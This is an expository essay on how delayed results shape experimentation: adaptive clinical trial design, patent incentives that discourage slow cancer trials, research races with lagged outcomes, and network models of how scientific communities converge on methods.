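Theoretical results for large trials are more reassuring. *Efficient Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-arm Trials with Prioritized Composite Endpoints* (2026) covers trials of several treatments in which statisticians compare pairs of patients on a ranked list of outcomes, for example survival first and then a less serious outcome. If they do not yet know the first outcome for a pair, they compare the pair on the next one. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the design keeps its large-sample properties when outcomes arrive late. As with the single learner's regret bounds, we can conclude little from this about a trial with 75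 patients.

### Whether a trial is worth the wait

Most trials, unlike the one at the hospital, mainly benefit patients outside them, so the delay causes a different problem. In *A Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Model of Sequential Experimentation with Delayed Response*, Chick, Forster and Pertile (2017) study a planner who compares a new treatment with the standard one and then chooses one for a large population. The planner enrols patients in pairs, one on each treatment, and pays for every pair.

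The trial can have up to three stages. In the first, the planner enrols pairs without seeing any outcomes. In the second, outcomes from early pairs arrive while the planner is still enrolling new ones, so the planner can stop when the evidence is strong enough. In the third, enrolment has ended and the planner waits for the outcomes of patients still in the pipeline before choosing a treatment. To decide whether to enrol another pair, the planner needs the current estimate of the new treatment's benefit and the number of pairs enrolled so far. That number and the lag determine how many pairs are in the pipeline.

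The planner's best choice depends on how good the new treatment looks beforehand. If it looks much better or much worse than the standard one, the planner should skip the trial and choose a treatment now. If the case is closer, it can be best to run a trial of fixed size that ends before any outcomes arrive. If the two treatments look about equally good, the planner should run a trial that reaches the second stage, where the planner uses early outcomes to decide when to stop.

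Chick and colleagues apply the model to drug-eluting stents, small tubes that hold a coronary artery open and release a drug. A real trial had compared them with bare metal stents in 1,058 patients, or 529 pairs. The doctors enrolled everyone in seven months and measured outcomes after a year, so enrolment ended before the first one-year outcomes came in. At that rate they could have enrolled 907 pairs in a year, so the lag is 907 pairs. The model assumes that each pair costs $200, a year of healthy life is worth $50,000, two million patients will get whichever stent the planner chooses, and benefits lose 1 percent of their value for each year of delay.

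If the planner initially thinks the two stents are about equally good, the best design is worth about $20 million more than the 529-pair trial and about $10 million more than the best trial whose size is fixed in advance. That is $10 and $5 for each of the two million patients. In the range where the best design uses a second stage, it picks the right stent at least 96 percent of the time. The pipeline patients' outcomes overturn the choice the planner would have made on stopping enrolment in at most 3 percent of cases.

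Most of the cost of a trial here comes from delay. Suppose the planner already expects the new stent to be worth $2,000 more per patient than the old one, or $4 billion across two million patients. Delaying that benefit by a year costs about $40 million, while enrolling 529 pairs costs about $106,000. Even a tiny trial delays the choice by at least a year, so a planner should run either no trial or one of a reasonable size.

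Chick and colleagues also varied the speed of enrolment. Halving it halved the number of patients in the pipeline and increased the advantage of adapting to early outcomes, but it made the trial as a whole worth less. Enrolling patients slowly just to adapt more would have been a mistake here.

In this model, two million patients benefit however long the trial takes, so a longer lag reduces the value of the result only through the discount rate. The lag would reduce that value much more if a better stent were likely to appear in five years, because the result would then be useful for only a few years. The planner would be in much the same position as the hospital with 100 patients.

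### Cancer drugs and the patent clock

Few trials follow designs like these. In their 2015 review, Villar and colleagues said that hardly any of the bandit theory had been used in trials, and Williamson and colleagues report that critics have long named delayed outcomes as one of the main obstacles. Delays also affect which treatments are tested at all.

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) opens with the example of lung cancer drugs. Eight had been approved in the United States in the previous five years, all for patients with the most advanced form of the disease. One of them, Avastin, extended survival from 10.3 months to 12.3. No drug had ever been approved to prevent lung cancer, and only six had been approved to prevent any cancer. This pattern might reflect what science can do or what patients will pay for, but Budish and colleagues suggest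 that the time it takes to test a drug also matters.

They give two reasons why a firm might avoid slow projects: managers may be more impatient than society, and the patent system gives slow projects less protection. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug firms usually file before they start testing the drug in patients, because if they wait, a competitor might file first or the idea might leak. The patent therefore runs during testing. If a firm's trials take 20 years, it has no protection left when it starts selling, and competitors can copy the drug immediately.

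Budish and colleagues compare the value of a drug to the firm with its value to society, both in discounted years. If a year's benefit is worth 5 percent less for each year it is put off, a successful drug that takes L years to reach the market gives society

0.95^L / (1 − 0.95)

years of use and gives the firm

(0.95^L − 0.95^20) / (1 − 0.95)

years of monopoly. The 5 percent covers both ordinary discounting and the chance that something better replaces the drug. For an impatient firm, the second formula uses a number below 0.95.

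Two prostate cancer trials from 2011 give realistic values for L. One tested a treatment for metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread to other parts of the body) and took 3 years. The other tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread and took 18 years, because most of these patients live a long time. A private firm paid for the first trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the second. The table applies the formulas to both lags, using illustrative discount rates.

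| Discounted years | 3-year lag | 18-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| Society's use of the drug | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| Monopoly for a firm as patient as society | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| Monopoly for an impatient firm (0.90 instead of 0.95) | 6.1 | 0.3 |
| Monopoly for a patient firm if the 20 years began at first sale | 11.0 | 5.1 |

The longer lag reduces the drug's value to society by a little over half, so a planner would also prefer the faster project, other things being equal. But it reduces the drug's value to the firm by more than 90 percent. If the patent began at first sale, a firm as patient as society would lose the same fraction as society. The model leaves out a 1984 law that extends some drug patents, so the real difference between the two losses is probably smaller than in the table.

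### Testing whether the lag is to blame

Nobody can observe the trials that firms decided not to run, so Budish and colleagues grouped patients by type and stage of cancer. A cancer trial usually has to show that patients live longer, so the usual survival time in a group is a good guide to how long a trial in that group would take. They matched survival data for each group with a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011.

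Groups of cancer patients with longer survival had fewer trials. Nearly 12,000 trials were for patients with metastatic cancer, about 10 percent of whom live for five years. Just over 6,000 were for patients with localized cancer, about 70 percent of whom live that long. Recurrent cancers, which have very poor survival, had more than 17,000 trials, and prevention had about 500. A rough adjustment for the years of life lost to each stage did little to change this pattern.

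Budish and colleagues point out that this pattern doesn't prove much. Early cancers might offer fewer promising ideas for drugs, and even if the lag does discourage research, a planner would also run fewer slow trials. They therefore ran two more tests.

According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study by Budish and colleagues, trials of drugs for leukaemias and lymphomas routinely measure white blood cell counts instead of survival. A trial for a less deadly blood cancer therefore need not take longer. Among cancers where regulators accept such early measures, Budish and colleagues found no tendency for groups with longer survival to have fewer trials. That tendency would probably have appeared there too if early cancers were simply harder to find drugs for. This is fairly good evidence that the delay in results itself reduces research, although blood cancers may differ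 from others in other ways.

The second test compares trials funded by firms with trials funded by governments and other public bodies. Both kinds become rarer as survival gets longer, but firms' trials drop off significantly faster. This is the evidence that firms avoid slow research more than they should. It is less secure because public funders may deliberately choose trials that firms have passed over, which would make the gap between the two groups larger than the difference in their patience. The study's account does fit the history of the six approved prevention drugs, all of which relied on either early measures or publicly funded trials.

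Neither test separates the effect of impatience from the effect of patent terms running down during trials. Budish and colleagues say this, and Williams (2019), in *What inventions are we missing?*, says that the estimates "cannot speak directly to patents". The estimates are still relevant to policies that accept reliable early measures or subsidize research with long lags.

### The size of the loss

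According to Williams, the authors estimated the cost by converting the gap between survival trends for blood cancers and for other cancers into 1.07 lost years of life per patient. For all Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003, this came to 890,000 lost years, or $89 billion at $100,000 per year.

This estimate needs stronger assumptions than the first test. The test compares blood cancers with one another, whereas the estimate assumes that, with equally short trials, survival in other cancers would have improved as much as in blood cancers. If blood cancers were also easier to treat, the estimate is too high. It also includes harm from long lags that a planner couldn't avoid, because some slow trials are not worth running even for society. Better incentives could therefore prevent only part of the harm, and the study doesn't measure how much.

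IFP, an American think tank, uses the study to argue for wider use of early measures. It says regulators relied on them in 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers and 53 percent for solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research. It also cites the study's estimate that cutting the lag by a year increases research investment by 7 to 23 percent. These results all come from the 2015 study, so they don't add independent support.

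A later study, *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, disputes the claim that drug companies avoid cancers with long survival. It found that the cancer trials they sponsored in the least developed countries were mostly for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer. Five-year survival at stage III is about 72 percent for breast cancer, 99 percent for prostate cancer and 89 percent for colorectal cancer, compared with 20 percent for stomach cancer and 31 percent for liver cancer at stage IIIA.

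This objection is weak because it compares cancers of different organs, and breast and prostate cancer are common diseases with large markets. Budish and colleagues' pattern concerns the stage of the disease, so a firm that runs many breast cancer trials could still be running nearly all of them in patients whose cancer has already spread, as their account predicts. Evidence that firms pay for as many early-stage as late-stage trials of the same cancer would be a stronger objection.

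### Why a planner and a firm avoid different trials

A planner turns down a slow trial when too few people are left to benefit from the answer, or when the loss from waiting outweighs the value of the answer. A firm may turn it down even if millions of people would benefit, because by the time the results arrive it can no longer charge for the drug.

Budish and colleagues imagine a vaccine that men receive at 20 to protect them from prostate cancer in their fifties or later. A trial might take 30 years. At the 5 percent discount rate used above, the vaccine would still give society about 4.3 discounted years of use, a quarter of what a drug with a 3-year lag would give. If the vaccine prevented enough deaths, a planner would fund the trial. A firm would get no years of monopoly, so making the vaccine more effective would not persuade it to fund the trial.

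This makes slow methods vulnerable in a way the bandit models leave out. A greedy learner drops a method because its early results look bad, but a firm can pass over a slow method even when it believes the method is the best available. Every other firm works under the same patent law and can do the same. If they all do, nobody collects the evidence that would show how good the method is. The firms may still pursue many drugs, but nearly all will be ones they can test quickly.

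The remedies also differ. A reliable early measure helps both the planner and the firm because results arrive sooner. Starting patent terms later or subsidizing slow research gives firms a reason to run trials that a planner would already have wanted, but the trials take just as long. The public sector can also fund these trials directly. Williams told MIT News that it is more willing than firms to invest in long projects, although in the registry it too runs fewer trials where patients live longer.

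## A research race in which every experiment reports late

Competition, like patent law, can discourage a firm from doing slow research. While the firm waits ten years for a result, a competitor that started earlier may already have the winning experiment under way. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models a race of this kind and compares it with what a single funder would do.

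They introduce it with the search for planets around other stars. Several teams had been looking since the 1970s without finding any. A student choosing a thesis topic in the early 1980s could still be hopeful, but one of those teams might have been about to succeed. By 1992, when Didier Queloz began his doctorate with Michel Mayor, another decade of failure had made success look less likely but had discouraged many competitors. Queloz joined the search anyway, and he and Mayor found the first such planet in 1995.

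### How confident an investor has to be

The model has one risky method, which is either feasible or not. Investors arrive one after another, and each decides what share of their resources to put into it. The first success wins a prize and ends the race. Everyone sees how much the others have invested and every result as it arrives, so all investors always agree on the probability that the method is feasible.

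Suppose the first group to protect citrus trees by gene editing, which may be impossible, wins a $100 million prize. A year of research at full speed costs $20 million, or 0.2 of the prize, and Klein and colleagues call this cost α. If the method is feasible, a year of full-speed research produces λ = 0.7 successes on average. Results arrive after a lag of Δ years, and investors discount future money at r = 5 percent a year.

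Take an investor with no rivals who invests an amount k. If p₀ is the probability that the method is feasible, the expected payoff is

−αk + e^(−rΔ) × λ × k × p₀

The investor pays the cost αk now. The chance of a success is λ × k × p₀, and the factor e^(−rΔ) reduces the value of the prize because it comes Δ years later. The amount k multiplies both terms, so it does not affect whether the total is positive. The investor should invest only if

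p₀ > (α / λ) × e^(rΔ)

Without a lag, the investor needs to be at least 29 percent sure that the method is feasible. With a lag of 7.3 years, which Klein and colleagues give as the median time from a new drug's first human trial to its approval, the threshold rises to 41 percent. The threshold depends on the lag and the discount rate only through their product, so doubling the discount rate has the same effect as doubling the lag.

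The threshold also determines how much research gets done before everyone gives up. Each failure makes the method look less likely to be feasible. In this example, a year of full-speed research without a success roughly doubles the odds against the method, because e^0.7 is about 2. Research continues until the belief has fallen to the threshold, which I will write as p*. Writing Ω(p) = (1 − p) / p for the odds against, the total investment is

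(1 / λ) × ln[Ω(p*) / Ω(p₀)]

or zero if p₀ is already below p*. The table applies this formula to a method that investors think has a 60 percent chance of being feasible.

| Lag | Belief needed to invest | Total investment, in years of full-speed research | Chance of finding the cure if it is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 1.9 | 73% |
| 10 years | 0.47 | 0.75 | 41% |
| 20 years | 0.78 | 0 | 0% |

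For this method, investment falls to zero once the lag exceeds about 15 years. This effect comes entirely from discounting. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Marlats, Klein and Ménager, 2023), an earlier version of the work, leaves out discounting, so its threshold is α / λ whatever the lag. Perfectly patient investors would do 1.9 years of research even if each result took a century to arrive.

A lag is most likely to rule out methods that barely pass the threshold. If the method had only a 30 percent chance of being feasible, it would be worth trying without a lag but not with a lag of even one year. A larger prize can offset the lag. With a prize of $1 billion and the same research costs, the threshold would be about 3 percent without a lag and 8 percent with a lag of 20 years, so the 30 percent method would be worth trying in both cases.

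### Why a single funder invests in waves

Suppose one agency pays for all the research and collects the prize, and the lag is ten years. At the start it has no outstanding results, so it works at full speed. After about four months there is a 13 percent chance that an experiment already under way will succeed, and after a year the chance would be 30 percent. In that case, everything the agency spends while it waits is wasted, because it already has a cure on the way. Klein and colleagues call this the risk of wasteful duplication. Before the first results arrive, it equals

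p₀ × [1 − e^(−λ × outstanding investment)]

where the outstanding investment is all the research that has not yet reported.

The agency can reduce this risk by waiting. Suppose it planned to work for a while and then stop for good. The last experiments in that plan would be the most likely to duplicate earlier ones. The agency would do better to hold back a little of the money for those experiments until the outstanding results arrive, and spend it only if none was a success. So it should never stop permanently while the method still looks good enough to justify a fresh attempt.

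Klein and colleagues show that gradually reducing spending can't be optimal for the agency either. On a gradually declining path, the agency would have to be indifferent at every moment between spending slightly more and slightly less. This requires a higher duplication risk now to go with higher spending one lag later. If the agency slowed down before the first results came in, the duplication risk would still rise until they did, so its spending a lag later would have to rise too, contradicting the decline. If it slowed down only after the first results, the same condition would require it to spend more than its maximum.

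For any lag above zero, the best plan therefore alternates between periods of falling and rising investment, provided the method is worth trying at all. Klein and colleagues prove this but do not work out the exact schedule, which is hard to do because each decision depends on spending a full lag earlier.

### What happens when the investors are rivals

Now replace the agency with independent investors, each of whom arrives once and wins only if their own experiment is the first to succeed. An investor needs the method to be feasible and also needs everyone whose results are still outstanding to have failed. The probability of both is

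current belief × e^(−λ × outstanding investment)

and Klein and colleagues call it the attractiveness of investment. Investors put in everything they have if it is above the threshold and nothing if it is below.

When the chance of feasibility is 60 percent and results take ten years to arrive, the first investors face no competition and invest fully. After about four months, the work already under way has reduced the attractiveness of investing from 0.60 to the threshold of 0.47, and investment stops. It does not resume for more than nine years, because no results arrive in that time and the risk that someone has already won does not change. Klein and colleagues call this an *investment break*.

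In the tenth year the early results begin to arrive. Each failure makes the method look slightly worse, but it also removes a rival, so on balance investing becomes more attractive. New investors enter until that gain is gone. Each invests the amount invested ten years earlier, multiplied by the current estimated probability that the method is feasible. The cycle then repeats with smaller and smaller amounts.

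| Start of wave | Belief during the wave | Investment, as a share of full speed | Work done, in months at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 60% | 100% | 4.1 |
| Year 10 | 60% falling to 54% | 60% falling to 54% | 2.4 |
| Year 20 | 54% falling to 51% | 32% falling to 27% | 1.2 |

Each wave lasts about four months, so about 97 percent of the time nobody is investing. An investor who is only 54 percent confident in year 20 invests, even though one who is 60 percent confident in year 5 does not. Queloz was in the later investor's position in 1992, when the search looked less promising but also less crowded.

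With these numbers, breaks appear only if the lag exceeds about one year. Klein and colleagues' own examples use a lag of one year and a discount rate of almost zero. If investors start 40 percent confident, the field is idle about half the time. If they start 90 percent confident, they invest fully for 3.7 years and then gradually invest less, but never stop completely.

### The same total, spent too early

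The rivals invest the same total as the agency, 8.9 months of full-speed research in the ten-year example. Both stop when the belief falls to the same threshold, because below it even an investor without competitors would lose money. Investors have no reason to hold back in the hope of benefiting from others' work, the usual worry about shared research, because each has only one chance to invest and gets nothing from anyone else's success.

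The rivals invest too early. After the first wave, competition drives each investor's expected profit to zero, so the whole race is worth only as much as its first four months, about $0.9 million, even though more than half of the work comes later. Without a lag, the race would be worth about $15.9 million.

An agency could do better than the rivals by copying their first wave and delaying the second. The rivals start the second wave, 2.4 months' worth of work, in year 10, while results from the first are still coming in. The agency could wait four more months for the remaining results and then do the same work only if every result was a failure. This raises the expected value to about $1.05 million. The best plan must be worth at least that much, but the gain is small compared with what the lag has already cost.

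Giving the rivals more freedom over timing does not help them. In one extension, Klein and colleagues let investors choose when to invest, and those who succeed at the same moment share the prize. Investment then comes in lumps exactly one lag apart, because everyone would rather see the previous results first. In the ten-year example, the first lump contains about 97 percent of all the research, compared with 46 percent in the first wave when investors arrive one by one. So many people invest at the start that everyone's expected profit is zero, and the $0.9 million disappears.

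Marlats and colleagues also modeled a contest in which an organizer keeps all the outcomes secret until a deadline and then divides the prize among those who succeeded. This secrecy cannot raise the total payoff, and it lowers the payoff when lags are short. For a method with a 60 percent chance of being feasible and no discounting, the best such contest leads to 1.06 years of research instead of 1.9. It is worth about $10.2 million, the same as the open race when the lag is longer than about a year. An agency that didn't mind waiting could get close to $16.3 million by running a long series of small trials, starting each one after seeing the results of the last.

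### Uncertain lags and rising costs

Researchers rarely know exactly how long they will have to wait for results. When investors know only the range in which the lag falls, breaks in investment still occur if the shortest possible lag is long enough, but only finitely many times. Suppose the lag could be anything from 9 to 11 years. The first break lasts about 8.7 years, and each later one is two years shorter, because each wave's results arrive over a period two years longer than the wave itself. After the fifth break, which lasts about eight months, investment never stops again.

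This version still assumes that all experiments share the same unknown lag. Klein and colleagues cite drug development times of 8 to 223 months from first human trial to approval. If lags differ, a latecomer with a fast experiment can overtake someone who started years earlier. Klein and colleagues think breaks might still occur under some conditions when lags differ, but have not proved it.

Breaks disappear when research gets more expensive the faster an investor does it. The first dollar is then always worth spending, so investors slow down without stopping. Investment can still rise and fall, but only if the lag is within a certain range, which runs from about half a year to 110 years with a 60 percent chance of feasibility and the numbers used above. These waves therefore seem much more robust than complete breaks, which depend on costs that rise in strict proportion to the work.

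Klein and colleagues suggest that lags help explain why real investment is lumpy. One study they cite found that American firms' research spending between 1968 and 2020 alternated between inactivity and sharp increases, and another found no equipment investment in 21 percent of Norwegian observations. This is weak support for their explanation, because individual firms could invest in bursts for many other reasons, such as the fixed cost of starting a project, and buying equipment is not research. Their model predicts that a whole field will pause at once, for roughly as long as its experiments take. A better test would be whether fields with slower experiments pause for longer.

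### Partners who wait for each other

Late information also produces cycles of effort among people working together, for a different reason. Gordon, Marlats and Ménager (2021), in *Observation delays in teams and effort cycles*, study partners on a project that needs only one success and that everyone knows to be feasible. Partners learn of their own successes immediately but see each other's only after a delay, which makes this a sharing delay rather than a lag.

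The partners alternate between working as hard as they can and not working at all. Each rests because another partner may already have finished the job, which would make further work pointless. An investor in a race also stops because a rival may already have won, but the rival's win would hurt that investor. One partner's success would benefit all the partners, so each is tempted to let the others do the work.

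A small delay can therefore help a team. Gordon and colleagues find that it makes patient partners work harder on average and finish sooner, probably because partners who can't immediately see whether someone else has succeeded have less to gain from a short wait. When information travels faster, rest periods are shorter but more frequent. According to AMSE's seminar notice for the paper, *Lucie Ménager*, members of larger teams put in less effort on average but are still better off.

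*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) considers two players who see each other's choices but never each other's results. They experiment more than they would if the results were public. When one player keeps trying the risky option, the other can't tell whether the first has had a success or is still exploring. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), AI firms see each other's internal progress only after a lag. A longer lag makes it more tempting to break an agreement to slow down, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

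### What one risky method leaves out

In Klein and colleagues' model, investors can only work on the risky method or do nothing. The model can therefore show how a lag discourages people from trying a long shot, but not how to divide effort among several methods. In the citrus example, an agency waiting for its gene-editing results could test resistant rootstock in the meantime. That work would also be wasted if the gene editing succeeded. But if the gene editing turned out to be impossible, the agency would already be ten years into a second method. Neither the belief threshold nor the duplication formula measures the value of this backup.

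Having several methods also changes the effect of a failure, which in a race with one method always brings the end of research closer. In *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024), a searcher has infinitely many different projects, and becoming more pessimistic about one means becoming more optimistic about those not yet explored. The search can then go on forever, whereas in a standard bandit model it ends in finite time.

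Rivals with several methods may also choose the wrong mix. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2024) studies two firms that each choose between an established method and a riskier, innovative one. The firms put more effort into the innovative method than they would as a cartel, unless they are equally good at exploiting it or there is no patent protection. If the established method gave results sooner, a long delay would presumably make the innovative method less appealing, but nobody seems to have worked out whether this effect would be larger than that of competition.

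The model also leaves out much of the value of learning, because the first success ends the race and the agency has no later choices to improve. This is why its threshold is the same as that of an investor who invests only once. If a success also showed which related projects were worth starting, the agency should be willing to try methods below the threshold. Klein and colleagues mention this possibility because the 1995 discovery opened a new field that benefited many other teams. They leave it for later work.

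Finally, the race has no deadline. The agency's advantage over the rivals comes from waiting for results and then investing again, as often as it likes. If a cure were useless after year 20, an agency with a ten-year lag could make only one more attempt after seeing its first results, and it would have to start as soon as they arrived. With an eleven-year lag, it would have no time for a second attempt, so it would have the same reason as the rivals to do all of its research early.

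## A community of scientists that shares late results

The investors in the race always agree on how likely the method is to work, but scientists in most fields start with different opinions and see only some of each other's work. In the network models of such communities, these disagreements determine which methods anyone tests.

### How the model works

Two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, published the basic model in 1998, and Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, applied it to science in 2007. Scientists choose between an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one, which is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist has a belief between 0 and 1, the probability they give to the new method being better. Every round has four steps:

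1. Scientists whose belief is above 0.5 choose the new method, and the others choose the old one.
2. Each scientist runs a fixed number of trials of the method they chose.
3. Each scientist sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to.
4. Each scientist updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the old method succeeds half the time and the new one succeeds either 55 or 45 percent of the time. Each success with the new method then multiplies the odds that it is better by 55/45, and each failure divides them by the same number. A scientist who starts with a 0.4 probability that the new method is better, then sees 28 successes and 22 failures with it, raises that probability to 0.69 and switches.

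Results from the old method don't change anyone's beliefs, because everyone already knows how well it works. So once every scientist has chosen the old method, the community keeps using it permanently.

Zollman shows how easily this can happen with four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The last two test it. The treatment is better, but each experiment has a 40 percent chance of giving a misleading result, and both do, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. Once all four have seen both results, their beliefs fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, all below 0.5, so nobody tests the treatment again. If the most hopeful researcher had seen only her own result, her belief would have been about 0.56, and she would have run another experiment.

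### Fewer links, better answers, longer waits

Zollman simulated communities with three kinds of network. In a *cycle*, the scientists form a ring and each sees the results of two neighbours. In a *wheel*, one scientist in the ring is also linked to everyone else. In a *complete* network, everyone sees everyone's results. He made the new method the better one, gave the scientists random beliefs, and ran each network 10,000 times. A run succeeded if every scientist became more than 99.99 percent sure that the new method was better.

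The cycle succeeded most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster when it succeeded. Zollman then tried every possible network of up to six scientists. Among those with six, the success rate ranged from about 80 to 90 percent, and the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to well over a thousand. Networks with fewer links were generally slower and more reliable.

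Zollman explains this by how scientists respond to unlucky results. When the new method did worse than expected, about four times as many scientists changed methods in the complete network of six scientists as in the most reliable network of that size. When only one scientist was still testing the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to lose that tester in the next round. In a sparse network, a run of bad results misleads only the scientists who see it, and the others keep collecting evidence that can correct the mistake.

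His later version of the model, motivated by the ulcer case, lets scientists be uncertain about both methods. One succeeds 50 percent of the time and the other 49.9 percent, each scientist runs 1,000 trials per round, and the simulation stops after 10,000 rounds. The cycle again did best, but the complete network did better when the scientists began with very firm opinions. Firm opinions already prevent a community from dropping a method too soon, and scientists who were both stubborn and poorly informed often failed to agree before the simulation stopped.

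### Easy problems and cautious scientists

How much a sparse network helps depends heavily on how hard the problem is. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations with different parameter values. With ten scientists running 1,000 trials each per round, the cycle's advantage was under 2 percentage points when the new method succeeded 51 percent of the time, and zero when it succeeded 52.5 percent of the time or more. With differences that large, almost every community finds the better method, and having fewer links only slows the community down.

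Larger communities also gain less from using a cycle. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original difference of 0.1 percentage points, the complete network succeeded in 99.12 percent of runs and the cycle in all of them. But the cycle needed 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. Few fields would accept a wait about a hundred times longer for less than one percentage point of reliability.

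Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network do better than the cycle in this model, so they don't dispute the direction of Zollman's result. They conclude that the result matters only when there are few scientists, the methods are nearly equally good, and each round produces little data. Those conditions may be common at the start of a difficult research programme.

A more serious challenge concerns how scientists decide to switch methods. In Zollman's model, a scientist whose belief falls from 0.51 to 0.49 switches immediately. Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, rebuilt the model to test this assumption and several others. In one version, scientists switch only after the rival method has looked better for ten rounds. In another, they treat two methods as equally good unless the estimated success rates differ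 by more than 0.1. Either change removed the cycle's advantage, and in some cases the complete network did better.

Frey and Šešelja also let the methods improve or decline with use. Both begin with success rates near one half, but the better one gradually approaches 1 and the worse one approaches 0. Scientists who abandon the better method therefore always return to it eventually, and the simulations measure how long this takes.

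The delay in switching seems more realistic than the instant switch in Zollman's model, because scientists have equipment and skills tied to one method, and a good method can give poor results for a year. If a field's scientists are already slow to switch, there is little reason to restrict what they can read.

Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, describes a different family of models, in which scientists working on one theory also find evidence about its rivals, for example a problem that a rival could explain. More communication then helps under a wide range of conditions. In bandit terms, the scientists still learn something about the other arms even if they all agree to work on the same one.

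### What went wrong with ulcers

In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer reported that he had examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. His study was careful, but it used a stain that shows the ulcer bacterium poorly. It ended most research on the bacterial theory of ulcers. A few doctors kept working on the theory, including John Lykoudis in Greece, who treated patients with antibiotics from 1958 but could not get his results published. Zollman suggests that the field might have found the answer sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's study, or if more people had been too stubborn to believe it.

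In *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, Frey and Šešelja checked this against the history. Physicians pursued both theories until the 1950s, then nearly all accepted the acid theory for about 30 years, and they agreed on bacteria in the mid-1990s. Frey and Šešelja therefore kept only the simulated histories in which the community agreed on the wrong theory at some point, but for less than a third of the time. In about 310,000 runs with each network, the cycle produced 21,705 such histories and the complete network produced 1,802. Communities with the complete network usually agreed on one theory too early to match the history.

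Frey and Šešelja conclude that wide sharing was probably not to blame, and that a lack of criticism or caution was more likely the cause. I would not put much weight on this, because their networks stay the same for the whole run, whereas Zollman's suggestion concerns a single study that reached far more readers than most. A sparsely connected field with one famous paper would also fit the history. Frey and Šešelja call the test a first step, since they have not matched the model's rounds or community sizes to real ones.

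The models also treat a misleading study as bad luck that more trials would correct, but Palmer's error was in his method. Another thousand biopsies with the same stain would have given the same result, so the field needed someone to use a different stain.

### A community that waits ten rounds

None of these network models includes a lag. The calculations below illustrate what a lag would do in Zollman's model and are not a published result.

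Suppose ten scientists all see each other's results. The old method succeeds 50 percent of the time and the new one 55 percent. Five scientists favour the new method and five the old, but only slightly, so everyone will follow the evidence as soon as it arrives. Each scientist runs ten trials a round, so the new method gets 50 trials in the first round.

Without a lag, the first 50 trials have about a 24 percent chance of showing a success rate below one half. This figure uses the normal approximation, which in effect counts half of the exact ties as below one half. If the observed rate is that low, all ten scientists choose the old method, and nobody tests the new one again.

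Now suppose each result takes ten rounds to arrive. Until then nobody has a reason to change methods, so the five supporters start 500 trials before they see any results. If all 500 results came in together, the chance that fewer than half were successes would be only about 1 percent. Because of the delay, the community explores for longer than its members would have chosen to.

In fact the results come in one round at a time. The first batch is as unreliable as before, so there is a 24 percent chance that everyone drops the new method in round 11. But 450 more trials are already under way, and their results will arrive whatever the scientists do, like the evidence from the surviving patients in Eick's information bank. If the later batches are good enough, the scientists return to the new method. Lock-in becomes a serious danger only if the 500 results taken together are misleading.

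How much this protection is worth depends on the difference between the methods.

| Success rate of the new method | Chance that one round of results misleads | Chance that ten rounds together mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 44% | 33% |
| 55% | 24% | 1% |
| 60% | 7% | almost 0 |
| 70% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

The community hardly needs the extra trials with a 70 percent method, and ten rounds are far too few with a 51 percent method. Zollman's setting, a 50.1 percent method and 1,000 trials per scientist per round, gives the same two figures as the first row. So a lag of ten rounds would have little effect in the very hard problems where he found that sparse networks help most, but a large effect in somewhat easier ones.

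The extra exploration also reduces early successes, because each scientist using the old method gets half a success fewer per round on average. In the 55 percent example, the community loses about 19 successes over 15 rounds without a lag and about 28 with one, compared with everyone using the new method from the start. Over 40 rounds, the losses are about 49 without a lag and 30 with one. The community with a lag does better overall after a little over twenty rounds, because from then on the expected loss from getting stuck on the old method for good is larger than the loss from the ten rounds without results.

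The lag helps here only because the scientists are greedy, so it doesn't follow that late results are good for science. If the scientists got their results immediately and agreed to keep testing both methods for ten rounds, they would have the same protection, and they could stop early if the new method turned out to be hopeless.

### Starting with the same favourite

All of this depends on the five scientists who favoured the new method at the start. If all ten had favoured the old one, a lag of ten or a hundred rounds would have made no difference.

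In Zollman's first simulations, each scientist's initial belief is drawn at random, so a group of ten would all favour the old method at the start in only about one run in a thousand. Real scientists are much more likely to agree at the start, because they read the same textbooks and often trained in the same few laboratories.

A single dissenter helps, but not as much as five do. One tester who runs ten trials a round has a 38 percent chance of getting misleading results in the first round, and a 16 percent chance that the combined results of ten rounds are misleading. Reducing that risk to 1 percent would take 50 rounds.

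A scientist who firmly believes in the new method is unlikely to give it up by mistake, with or without a lag. If the most hopeful scientist is 95 percent sure that the new method is better, or gives it odds of 19 to 1, and it is in fact better, Bayes' rule implies that the probability of shared evidence ever lowering this scientist to even odds is at most one in nineteen, however long the research goes on. For the most hopeful of Zollman's four researchers, whose odds are about 2 to 1, the limit is about one half. A lag is therefore most useful to a community whose members disagree but are not very confident.

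If a community starts out favouring one method, some of its scientists need to try the other without believing it is better. In Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman's variant of the model, which Rosenstock and colleagues also tested, each scientist usually picks the method with the best record but sometimes explores by trying the other at random. The complete network did worse than the cycle when scientists explored 5 percent of the time, and better when they explored 35 percent. Both effects faded as the better method became easier to recognise.

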